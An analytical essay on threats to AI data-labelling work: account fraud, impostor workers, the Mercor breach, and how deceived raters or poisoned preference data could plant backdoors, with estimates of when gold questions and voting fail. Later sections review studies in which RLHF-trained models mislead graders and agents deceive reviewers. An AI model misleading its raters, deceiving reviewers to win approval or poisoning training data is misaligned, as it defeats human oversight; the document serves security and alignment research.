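People who rent out their accounts can sometimes fairly be called partners in the fraud, but often the person who wants the account contacts them first. Data workers in Europe and North America receive emails from strangers who offer to work on their accounts for a share of the pay. In other gig work, such as food delivery, people commonly share accounts within families or with friends who cannot work legally, sometimes for nothing. A labeller may see the offer as a favour to someone in a poorer country.

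The lender takes most of the risk. The trader ends up with a name, an address and often a copy of an identity document, and nothing stops him from using them again elsewhere. The platform's records and the tax details identify the lender. If the platform notices, the lender loses the account, which may be his only source of income. Bartolome saw what might follow when members of the WhatsApp group learned that he had a Spanish number and identity document, and one of them invited him to join a credit card fraud against a Spanish hypermarket chain.

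Freelance programmers have been approached in the same way. Staff at The Coding Den, a programmers' community on the chat service Discord, warned members about a surge in scams involving the freelance site Upwork. They wrote that people who agreed to share an account could lose access to it or become victims of identity theft. A labeller in that position is also unlikely to report the trader, according to Stajano and Wilson's dishonesty principle.

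An attacker could use a borrowed account to get into a project chat and post false instructions. They would have the same instructions and colleagues as any other worker. No published case shows a spy or saboteur doing this. The people AlgorithmWatch met wanted wages or a quick payment, and a worker who lives on a share of an account's earnings needs to do the tasks well enough to keep it open.

### North Korean remote workers

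Impostors working for the North Korean government have already taken ordinary jobs at large companies. PYMNTS's *Fake Worker Scams Swamp Remote Hires* (2026) reports that they got into more than 300 American companies between 2020 and 2024 by posing as other people, and earned at least $6.8 million for the government. The article cites US Department of Justice figures reported by the Financial Times. That minimum averages only about $23,000 per company. The scheme has since spread to Europe.

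These operatives, like the account traders, depend on other people's identities. Some steal them, and others pay the owners of LinkedIn accounts for access. Other members of the scheme vouch for them, as former colleagues might. A labeller who lets a stranger use her identity cannot know whether that person is an unemployed graduate or is working for a state.

James Collier, who advises European clients at Google's threat intelligence group, described telling a company that one of its staff was a North Korean operative. The client asked if he was sure, because the man was "one of our best employees". Data-labelling companies are exposed to the same problem because they test raters mainly by the quality of what they submit. Poor work may be a sign of fraud, but an impostor who works carefully will pass these tests.

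PYMNTS names no data-labelling company among the victims, and a software or finance job at a large firm pays better and gives access to more systems than a rater's account does. But employers that interview candidates on video have more chances to notice an impostor than a platform that registers workers through an automated form, so a group that can get hired by those employers could probably register on the platform too. It may not bother, since rating projects end without notice and raters may wait days for tasks.

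### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, attackers stole personal data from Mercor, the company that recruited Katya, without fooling any of its contractors. They got in through malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many developers use to connect their applications to AI services.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its contractors dated 25 June, reports that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March. The intruder got in through malware inserted into certain versions of LiteLLM, software that Mercor was using, and downloaded data that included personal information about the letter's recipients. Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, though by its own dates the access lasted about a week. The copy that Massachusetts published leaves a blank where each letter named the stolen information. Mercor offered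 24 months of free credit monitoring, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the data could help someone borrow money in a contractor's name.

TeamPCP, the group that planted the code, designed it to collect logins, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Lapsus$, an older gang with a record of phishing and extortion, later claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan reported on 2 April that it was unclear how the gang had obtained it, and that Mercor did not answer specific questions about the claims. Security researchers believe that the two groups had recently begun to work together.

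| Question | What Mercor has confirmed | What others have claimed |
|---|---|---|
| How did the intruder get in? | Malware in LiteLLM | No rival account |
| When? | 24–30 March 2026 | No rival dates |
| What did the intruder take? | Data that included contractors' personal information | Lapsus$: up to four terabytes, including source code and database records |
| Were internal messages among it? | Not mentioned in the notice | Samples from Lapsus$ appear to include Slack data and support tickets |
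| Were recordings of contractors among it? | Not mentioned in the notice | Two videos that purportedly show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems |
| Did clients' secrets leak? | Not mentioned in the notice | Unconfirmed online reports about clients' datasets and projects |

Mercor had no need to discuss its clients in a letter to contractors about their own data, so its silence on a point does not settle it either way. Lapsus$ has a reason to exaggerate, because a larger theft supports a larger ransom demand. The samples make it likely that the gang has some data from Mercor, but they are weak evidence that it has four terabytes.

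Contractors have also gone to court. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary, lists at least seven class actions and mentions exposed biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. These details need checking against the court papers, but the screenshots are plausible because Katya had to install monitoring software, and a company that monitors its contractors' screens would hold such images.

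### Why stolen worker data could help an impostor

Personal data alone would make a message impersonating Mercor more convincing. If the Slack data are genuine, an attacker might also know which project a contractor was on, who led it and what people on it had recently complained about. In the experiment by Francia and colleagues, such details made participants more willing to open a link. Stolen records also helped criminals deceive Coinbase's customers.

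The timing also helped impostors. Mercor told contractors in early April that it was investigating an incident but didn't send the full notice until almost three months later. In between, contractors knew that something had gone wrong but not whether it affected them, so a fake message about the investigation would have seemed normal.

Even the genuine notice has features of a phishing message. It asks recipients to visit the website of a company they have probably never heard of and enrol with a personal code that stops working after 1 October 2026. It also says the service may ask for personal information to confirm their identity. These features are standard in American breach notices, and the letter provides a call centre where doubtful recipients can check. But it does not specifically warn them that someone might write to them in Mercor's name.

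Stolen recordings could also help someone impersonate a contractor when contacting the platform's support staff. Staff would find it harder to turn away an impostor who had the contractor's identity documents, project history and possibly recordings of their face and voice. This is an inference from what Lapsus$ claims to hold, and nobody has reported such a case at Mercor.

Phishing that uses the stolen data is reasonable to expect, but no case has been confirmed, and neither Mercor's notice nor Nolan's article mentions one. Nolan wrote only days after the intrusion, which was too early to tell, and Mercor, writing in June, might not have wanted to discuss it. Victims would also struggle to connect an attack to the breach, because a contractor who received a false message with her correct project name could not tell whether the sender had found the name in Mercor's files, bought it from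 a colleague or read it on Reddit.

### What the attackers wanted

Money and identity documents are the attackers' goals with the most evidence. Fake recruiters collect fees and identity documents, account sellers take payments, and traders need residents' identities to open accounts. North Korean operatives similarly aim to earn wages under false names for as long as possible.

There is less evidence about confidential material. If Lapsus$ is telling the truth, thieves took internal messages and source code from a data-labelling company, but they used malicious software to do it. Anyone who works on a borrowed account also sees the project's instructions, though the people AlgorithmWatch met used them only to get paid. None of these cases shows an outsider deceiving a labeller to obtain a developer's secrets, or anyone trying to change labels or ratings.

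That pattern partly reflects which victims find out. Someone who pays $60 for software to start a fake job eventually notices that the promised iMac has not arrived, and can complain to a bank, a consumer group or the police. A rater who followed a false instruction would still be paid as usual. The developer might see some odd ratings, but would have little reason to suspect an attacker when hurried or careless work could explain them, and even less reason to publish what it found.

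## How far can deceived raters change what a model learns?

Suppose someone posing as a rater's team lead sends her a message that leads her to mark the more evasive of two chatbot answers as the better one. The project's records now contain a preference for evasion, with no sign that anyone deceived her. To affect the chatbot, that label must not be outvoted by any other raters who saw the same pair, and it must shift the reward model's scores enough to change what the chatbot learns in training. A persuasive answer can also mislead a rater with no outsider involved, but the later steps are the same.

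### Outvoting a false label

A project can have several people rate the same pair and keep the majority's choice. If k raters (an odd number) each fall for a deception independently with probability p, the chance of a wrong majority is the sum of

C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

over every j from (k + 1)/2 to k. Here j is the number of deceived raters, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of k. With three raters, the sum is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 5% it comes to about 0.7%, and with five raters to about 0.1%.

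A false announcement in a shared channel means that raters' errors are no longer independent. If everyone on a project has seen it and each person has a 60% chance of believing it, a majority vote of three raters is wrong about 65% of the time and a majority vote of five about 68%, so adding raters makes the result slightly worse.

A project's average error rate does not show whether its raters err independently or because of a shared instruction. If such an instruction has a one-in-twelve chance of reaching the project, each rater is wrong 5% of the time on average, as in the independent case, but voting does not help.

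| How the errors arise | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater is deceived separately, with a 5% chance | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| A false instruction has reached everyone, and each has a 60% chance of believing it | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| There is a one-in-twelve chance that such an instruction arrives | 5% | 5.4% | 5.7% |

Some projects use only one rater per comparison, so no other rater can outvote a false label before it is used in training. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used a public dataset from Anthropic in which a single worker wrote each question and judged the two answers.

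### The limits of gold questions

Companies check raters by mixing gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer, into real work. These questions are good at catching careless raters, who make mistakes on all kinds of tasks. They can miss raters who follow a false instruction about one subject, because those raters may be accurate on everything else.

If the instruction affects 1% of items and the company picks 50 gold questions at random from ordinary work, the chance that at least one of them is affected is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 questions. Testing more raters on the same 50 does not help, because if the instruction affects none of those questions, every rater can score 100%.

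Even when the false instruction affects a gold question, a rater who gets one of 50 wrong still scores 98%. To detect the attack, the company would have to notice that many raters had missed the same question in the same way, and it would need an answer key written by someone who had not read the false instruction. If an attacker changes the rule book, the key may follow the false rule, and raters who apply the correct rule would then be marked wrong.

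### How the reward model treats false labels

The reward model is fairly tolerant of random mistakes. Suppose honest raters choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to A scoring one point higher. If 30% of the labels on such pairs are reversed at random, A's share drops to about 59% and its lead to about 0.37 points, but the reward model still ranks A first. If instead a false instruction leads 60% of raters to reverse their choice on such pairs, A's share falls to about 45% and B leads by about 0.19 points.

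*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) helps explain the difference. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that skips the reward model. For a simple class of models, it proves that reversing one comparison shifts the training signal by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. A similar result holds for simple reward models. Shifts in scattered directions largely cancel out, but a false instruction pushes every label it affects the same way, so the shifts add up.

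Experiments with random errors reveal little about deception. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a training method that gives less weight to suspicious labels, using 19,852 comparisons with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels reversed at random. The resulting model beat one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels in 53–55% of comparisons. But the method has to tell suspicious labels from sound ones, which is probably much harder when most raters on a subject agree on the wrong answer.

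Raters make mistakes more often on some pairs of answers than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats reversed preferences as common in human feedback and models the chance of a reversal as dependent on the pair. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that reward models memorise such errors and that the next stage of training passes the resulting bias on to the chatbot. In its examples, chatbots trained with uncorrected reward models complied with harmful requests framed as role play.

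### The 2023 experiment

Rando and Tramèr tested how many false ratings it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They simulated a dishonest rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. They then trained reward models and chatbots on the altered data.

Altering 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy at picking out the safer answer fell from about 75% to about 44%. That is below the 50% expected from chance, which means the model now favoured harmful answers. Without the secret word its accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

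The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 conversations, was false. In the final stage of training, the attacker no longer chooses or labels the answers, so the chatbot has to produce harmful answers itself before the corrupted reward model can reward them. A 3% share was enough if the developer trained on the data twice or if all the false examples concerned a single topic, but the single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

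These figures can be roughly compared with the gold-question calculation. If 60% of raters follow a false instruction, it has to apply to about one item in twelve to corrupt 5% of the labels. An instruction that broad would affect at least one of 50 gold questions about 99% of the time. An instruction that applies to only 1% of items would corrupt 0.6% of the labels, which was enough to mislead the reward model in 2023 but not the chatbot. On these numbers, an attack small enough to have a good chance of missing the gold questions would also be too small to change the chatbot.

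That reassurance is limited, because the experiment differed from a real rating project in several ways. The simulated project had one rater per pair and no quality checks, and it reused the same questions in both stages of training, all of which helped the attacker. The dishonest rater could also add a secret word, which a deceived rater who only compares finished answers cannot do. On the other hand, Rando and Tramèr could not choose questions suited to the model they were attacking.

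### Later experiments

Researchers have since given the simulated attacker different powers.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two attacks on 22 models, both of which relied on a trigger phrase in the question. One attack rewrote some of the preferred answers to mention a brand or a political subject. The other swapped the better and worse answers, which is closer to what a rater could do.

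The attacker in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the position of a rater. The attacker sees the questions and answers but can change only the labels, and tries to make the chatbot's answers longer without using a trigger.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an ordinary user who writes questions and votes the answers up or down. Some developers train on such votes, and a paid rater who writes her own questions has similar influence. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker slips in preference pairs that favour negative remarks about AI.

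| Study | What the attacker altered | Share of data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Questions and labels | 0.5% | Reward model favours harmful answers after the secret word |
| Rando and Tramèr | Questions and labels | 5% | Chatbot gives harmful answers after the secret word |
| Fu and colleagues | Questions and preferred answers | 3% | Mentions of the chosen subject rise by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
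| Fu and colleagues | Questions and order of preference | 5% | Helpfulness falls by 21 to 58 points; honesty by 0.2 to 12 |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels only | 5% | Answers 55–163% longer |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels only, chosen to save effort | 3.5–4% | Answers 27–127% longer |
| Hillel and colleagues | Users' questions and votes | 10% | Model picks a false claim in 51–65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5% |
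| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Preference pairs | 10% | Model learns the planted preference, but it only partly shows in the model's own answers |

The results from Fu and colleagues vary so much between models that no single percentage of poisoned data can serve as a safe limit. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less in others. The effect also grew steeply with the share of poisoned data.

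The figures from Kusaka and colleagues in the table come from a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, so 5% is about 8,000 labels. They cut the number of labels an attacker must reverse by up to 30%. A reward model represents each answer with a few thousand numbers, and when there are far more comparisons than that, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model. The attacker can pick the set that needs the fewest changes. But this requires seeing the whole labelled dataset and choosing which labels to reverse. Someone who posts a false announcement can do neither, so real attackers would probably need more false labels for the same effect.

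Hillel and colleagues found that a preference can appear in tests but barely affect normal use. Their poisoned model picked the false claim about an invented animal in most multiple-choice tests, but with 2,000 training examples it went back to its old knowledge when asked an open question about the animal. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the planted claim in only 16% of open answers.

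With insecure code, by contrast, the model used an unsafe shortcut in 60% of open-ended programming answers when only 10% of the data was poisoned. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to overturn what it knows. If so, deceived raters are less likely to teach a chatbot a new falsehood than to make it wordier, more evasive or sloppier.

Automation can give a few human labels more influence. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) examines a method in which a small set of human labels trains a weaker model, which then labels the data for a stronger one. The stronger model became more harmful as the poisoned share of the human-labelled set rose from 5% to 20%. Because that set is small, a saboteur would need far fewer false labels than if people labelled all the data.

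Other forms of automation reduce what raters can affect. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. It shows that attackers can poison this kind of training too, but they would do it through the training examples, since deceiving a rater would not help them.

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Hillel and colleagues also note that commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test.

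### Why 250 documents does not mean 250 ratings

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, using more text for larger models. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the trained models produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked even for the largest models, where they made up 0.00016% of the training text.

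The main experiment concerned pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, so it does not show that 250 false ratings could corrupt a chatbot of any size. An attacker who writes a document controls every word and can place the trigger right next to the behaviour it should cause, while a rater usually chooses between two answers that the model has already written. The model also learns directly from the document, whereas a rating usually affects the chatbot through the reward model and then through answers the chatbot produces itself.

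Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that, for ratings, the share of false data matters more than the number of false examples. Two passes through data with 3% false examples exposed the chatbot to more poisoned questions than one pass with 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. That is only one comparison, and votes gave a different result in Hillel and colleagues' study. There, 100 poisoned examples still had a strong effect when mixed with 10,000 clean ones. The model chose a false piece of financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% without poisoning.

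The two findings may be compatible. Honest ratings in Rando and Tramèr's data consistently favoured safe answers, so they counteracted the attacker's. Ordinary votes in Hillel and colleagues' data had little to do with the false news, so adding more of them did not cancel the poisoned ones. The number of false ratings may therefore matter most on subjects that honest raters seldom see, and their share of all ratings on subjects that honest raters see often. None of these experiments tested that directly.

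For labellers who write examples, the October 2025 result is more relevant. Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from questions paired with ideal answers. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Katya's first project for Mercor included writing ideal answers. An attacker who gave such a labeller false material would have more control over the text the model learns from than one who only changed a rater's votes.

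Still, the researchers did not carry out a complete attack on a finished product or test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. They also note that an adversary could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, but that there is less research on how practical this is than on poisoning public web text.

### Whether it has happened

These papers show that false ratings can change a model, but the researchers altered the data themselves in every experiment. Nobody has publicly shown that a real attacker has corrupted ratings through social engineering, and the published frauds against data workers include no such case.

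Such an attack could easily go undetected. Honest raters often disagree, and according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even annotators OpenAI had selected for high agreement agreed only 76% of the time. A false instruction that reversed 0.6% of the labels would be hard to notice amid that much disagreement. The finished model might also look normal, since most of the models Fu and colleagues poisoned changed by less than 2% when the trigger was absent.

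Even if users noticed a change in the model, that would not show that an attacker caused it. Models that learn from user feedback can develop faults without an attack, and Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. An investigator would need the old project messages as well as the ratings to tell a false instruction from a badly written one. The project may have closed months earlier, and its contractors may have lost access to the chat.

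This kind of attack might also be rare because it takes a lot of work for an uncertain result. The attacker has to reach enough raters and keep them following the false rule while people ask questions about it. The attacker cannot see which ratings the developer uses and may wait months to find out whether the model changed. Changing a model also offers no obvious way to make money, unlike stealing identity documents or a login.

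Anyone who mainly wants to influence a model has easier options than deceiving raters, such as publishing text that a developer may collect, voting on a chatbot's answers as an ordinary user, or taking a rating job themselves. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on preference training for models that handle both images and text, in which the preference labels remain correct. The attacker generates answers with the model, crafts poisoned examples from them and selects the ones that should do most to reverse a chosen preference. A project could therefore end up with a corrupted model even if all its raters follow the genuine rules.

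## Can an AI output manipulate the person who grades it?

A bad answer can itself mislead a rater into rewarding it, even if nobody gives her a false instruction. Sometimes the answer is just wrong and well written, as when a rater in a hurry prefers a chatbot's fluent, confident statement of an incorrect medicine dose to a hesitant answer that is correct. In other cases the model tends to be wrong convincingly, because earlier raters rewarded answers that seemed right and training strengthened whatever made them seem so. An agent in the middle of a task may also give a reviewer a false account of its work so that the reviewer approves it. Incidents involving the plotting library matplotlib and the UK AI Security Institute are relevant to this last case and belong with the attacks on release approvers.

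### Is it social engineering?

An agent that lies to a reviewer easily fits the definition of social engineering. Whether the other cases fit depends on what "deceiving" means in that definition. If it means causing a false belief, any wrong but convincing answer deceives the rater. If it means trying to cause one, a chatbot that simply gets a fact wrong has not deceived the rater.

Several arguments support the broad reading. Social engineering does not require a false identity, since a contributor can badger a maintainer under his own name. A rater misled by an AI output gives an approval she would have refused had she known the facts, and the developer ends up with the same false label as if a fraudster had posed as her team lead. Training on ratings also resembles the way fraudsters improve their stories. Fraudsters try several stories and keep the ones that work, while training produces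 many answers and strengthens the features of those that raters approve, which can lead to misleading answers even if nobody intends it.

The main objection is that deception normally involves knowing the truth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* quotes the safety report for OpenAI's o1 model, which defines deceiving users as knowingly giving them incorrect information or leaving out something crucial. It is hard to establish what a model knows, but a second, practical objection does not depend on that. Organisations fight social engineering by checking who sent a message, reporting the sender and closing the account, and these measures don't help when the wrong answer comes from the developer's own model. A term that covered every convincing error would also be too broad, since it would include misprints in textbooks.

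It therefore seems better to keep the term for agents that deceive a reviewer to get something done and for people who use a model to do the same, and not to apply it to isolated errors. A model whose training rewarded it for seeming right is a harder case, because its answers have been shaped by their effect on raters even though nobody intended to mislead them. Its raters need protection much as fraud targets do, whether or not the term applies.

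### Confident wording

A model can fool raters by sounding confident, even if nobody trained it to do so. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer the same kinds of request, sometimes in a confident tone and sometimes in a hesitant one. Workers recruited through Prolific then marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

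The workers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them in confident answers. They marked more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the hesitant answers, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Overall quality scores also rose with confidence (a correlation of 0.68), but this may be because better answers sound more confident.

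Carelessness does not explain this well. When the researchers slipped in answers to a different question in another part of the study, similar workers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. Facts were harder to judge. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, workers scored 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Their overall scores depended much more on refusals than on factual errors. However, the comparison rests on the researchers' own checks, and they knew what they expected to find.

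### What training on approval does

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used one model to answer two-choice questions about a long passage and another to write programs. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on general votes for chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

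Thirty-five paid freelancers from Upwork, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. Training the models raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were correct hardly more often.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that a rater accepted | Wrong outputs that a majority of three would accept (calculated) |
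|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 37% → 72% |
| Passages, general votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 45% → 79% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 21% → 47% |

The last column assumes that raters err independently and that all wrong outputs are equally convincing. Before training, a majority vote would have removed some errors. After training, it would have made the passage results worse and hardly changed the program results. Voting fails here for the same reason it fails when most raters believe a false instruction.

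An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two possible answers is worse than tossing a coin. The raters had three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They could only skim and had to rely heavily on the model's argument. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more plausible, and its programs were harder to read. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, 558 seconds against 540, so they do not seem to have been trying less hard.

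A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes why the model learned to do this. It reports that the original code cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to answer the question, and that the reward model did not see the passage at all. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by sounding right. In their rerun, the model chose the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

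They then switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave it and the reward model the missing text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but in the original it had stayed at about 50%. They tested only the setup based on general votes and did not repeat the human judgements.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the whole effect to the missing text, but their results do not quite support this. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have mattered too. They did not have the computing budget to test the two separately, because each run took eight powerful processors about three days.

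The programming result may be sounder. The code cut short roughly a third of the programming problems, which could have harmed the model's answers. But Chandna and his colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In a reply included in the post, Wen's team argues that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with little time cannot check long articles either. They still regard the deception as unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

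The dispute matters less for raters than for developers. Wen's participants accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever caused those models to write them, but it remains uncertain how often ordinary training produces such a model. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products that learned from users' feedback. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid raters provide the feedback.

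Other evidence is mixed. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six public model versions, some trained only on example answers and others also on preferences. The versions trained on preferences faked answers slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). With so few models, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

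### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models that, unlike those above, were instructed to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

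| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice; a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
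| AI systems | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

The AI systems did better than every group, although the best human persuaders stood to win £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI average. In a separate study, an AI system raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, relative to the control group. Participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus, so the stakes were small.

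Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

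The most worrying result for rating work is that participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). An answer that makes many claims could therefore win a rater's approval even if several are false.

The study did not test this directly, however. Participants gave opinions on policy questions, which often have no correct answer, and they had no instructions to look for mistakes. Raters usually have such instructions, and many of them read a finished answer instead of taking part in a conversation. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading helps voters more than raters, whose judgements enter the training data on the day they make them.

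### How closely the test subjects resemble working raters

The people in these experiments were mostly paid online workers, like many raters. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement of a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave participants a stronger reason to be accurate than most piece work does. The time limits are also realistic, since most data work is timed. Some feedback is given even faster, and Wen's team notes that the anonymous users who vote on chatbot answers may spend only a minute.

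Even so, the experiments are weaker evidence about doctors and lawyers who grade answers in their own fields. They may recognise a false claim without looking it up. They have rule books, and some have colleagues who review their work. But they read for hours on end, and many of the answers give them little to judge. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators may have no real preference between routine answers, and identical content in one dataset received ratings across the entire scale. An answer's tone could easily tip a choice that the rater does not much care about.

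### People who approve an agent's requests

Software developers who work with AI agents make a different kind of decision, and often many more of them. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, discusses an early Anthropic figure of 93% approval, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97%.

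A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they were willing to say no, though a developer may reject a plan only because she would do the work differently.

Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automatic check, the "auto mode" that Anthropic was introducing, blocked 89% of the same commands.

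Having a person review the commands that the automatic check allowed would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of those commands, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, so independent researchers should repeat it. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real developers. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

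The dangerous command in this test was not disguised, but most testers either did not read it or did not think about what it meant. An agent that described its command misleadingly might win even more approvals, but an attacker who relies on users approving out of habit has little need to mislead them. Many users switch off permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began that way.

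OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (ASI09) in its list of ten risks for AI agents, which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* announced in December 2025. Auth0, a company that makes login software, summarises ASI09 as using agents' human-like and persuasive qualities to manipulate people into unsafe actions. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained* calls it the only item on the list that treats the user's own reasoning as the target, and names undue respect for authority as one way to attack it. Zealynx sells security audits, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the risk.

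The category fits a developer who believes an agent's false explanation better than it fits one who clicks through her fiftieth request, because the second developer may not trust the agent at all and may just have stopped reading. The list has a separate item for rogue agents that pursue hidden or deceptive goals, so an agent that lies to a reviewer without an outside attacker could come under either heading.

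### What might help the rater

More time would probably help the raters in Wen's experiment. Groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers to the passage questions, so careful readers can usually work them out. But none of these experiments gave different raters different amounts of time to judge the same answers, so we don't know how much longer they would need. Hackenburg's slower, shorter AI replies were much less persuasive, which suggests that giving readers less text to check would also help. However, the researchers changed speed and length together, so either could be responsible.

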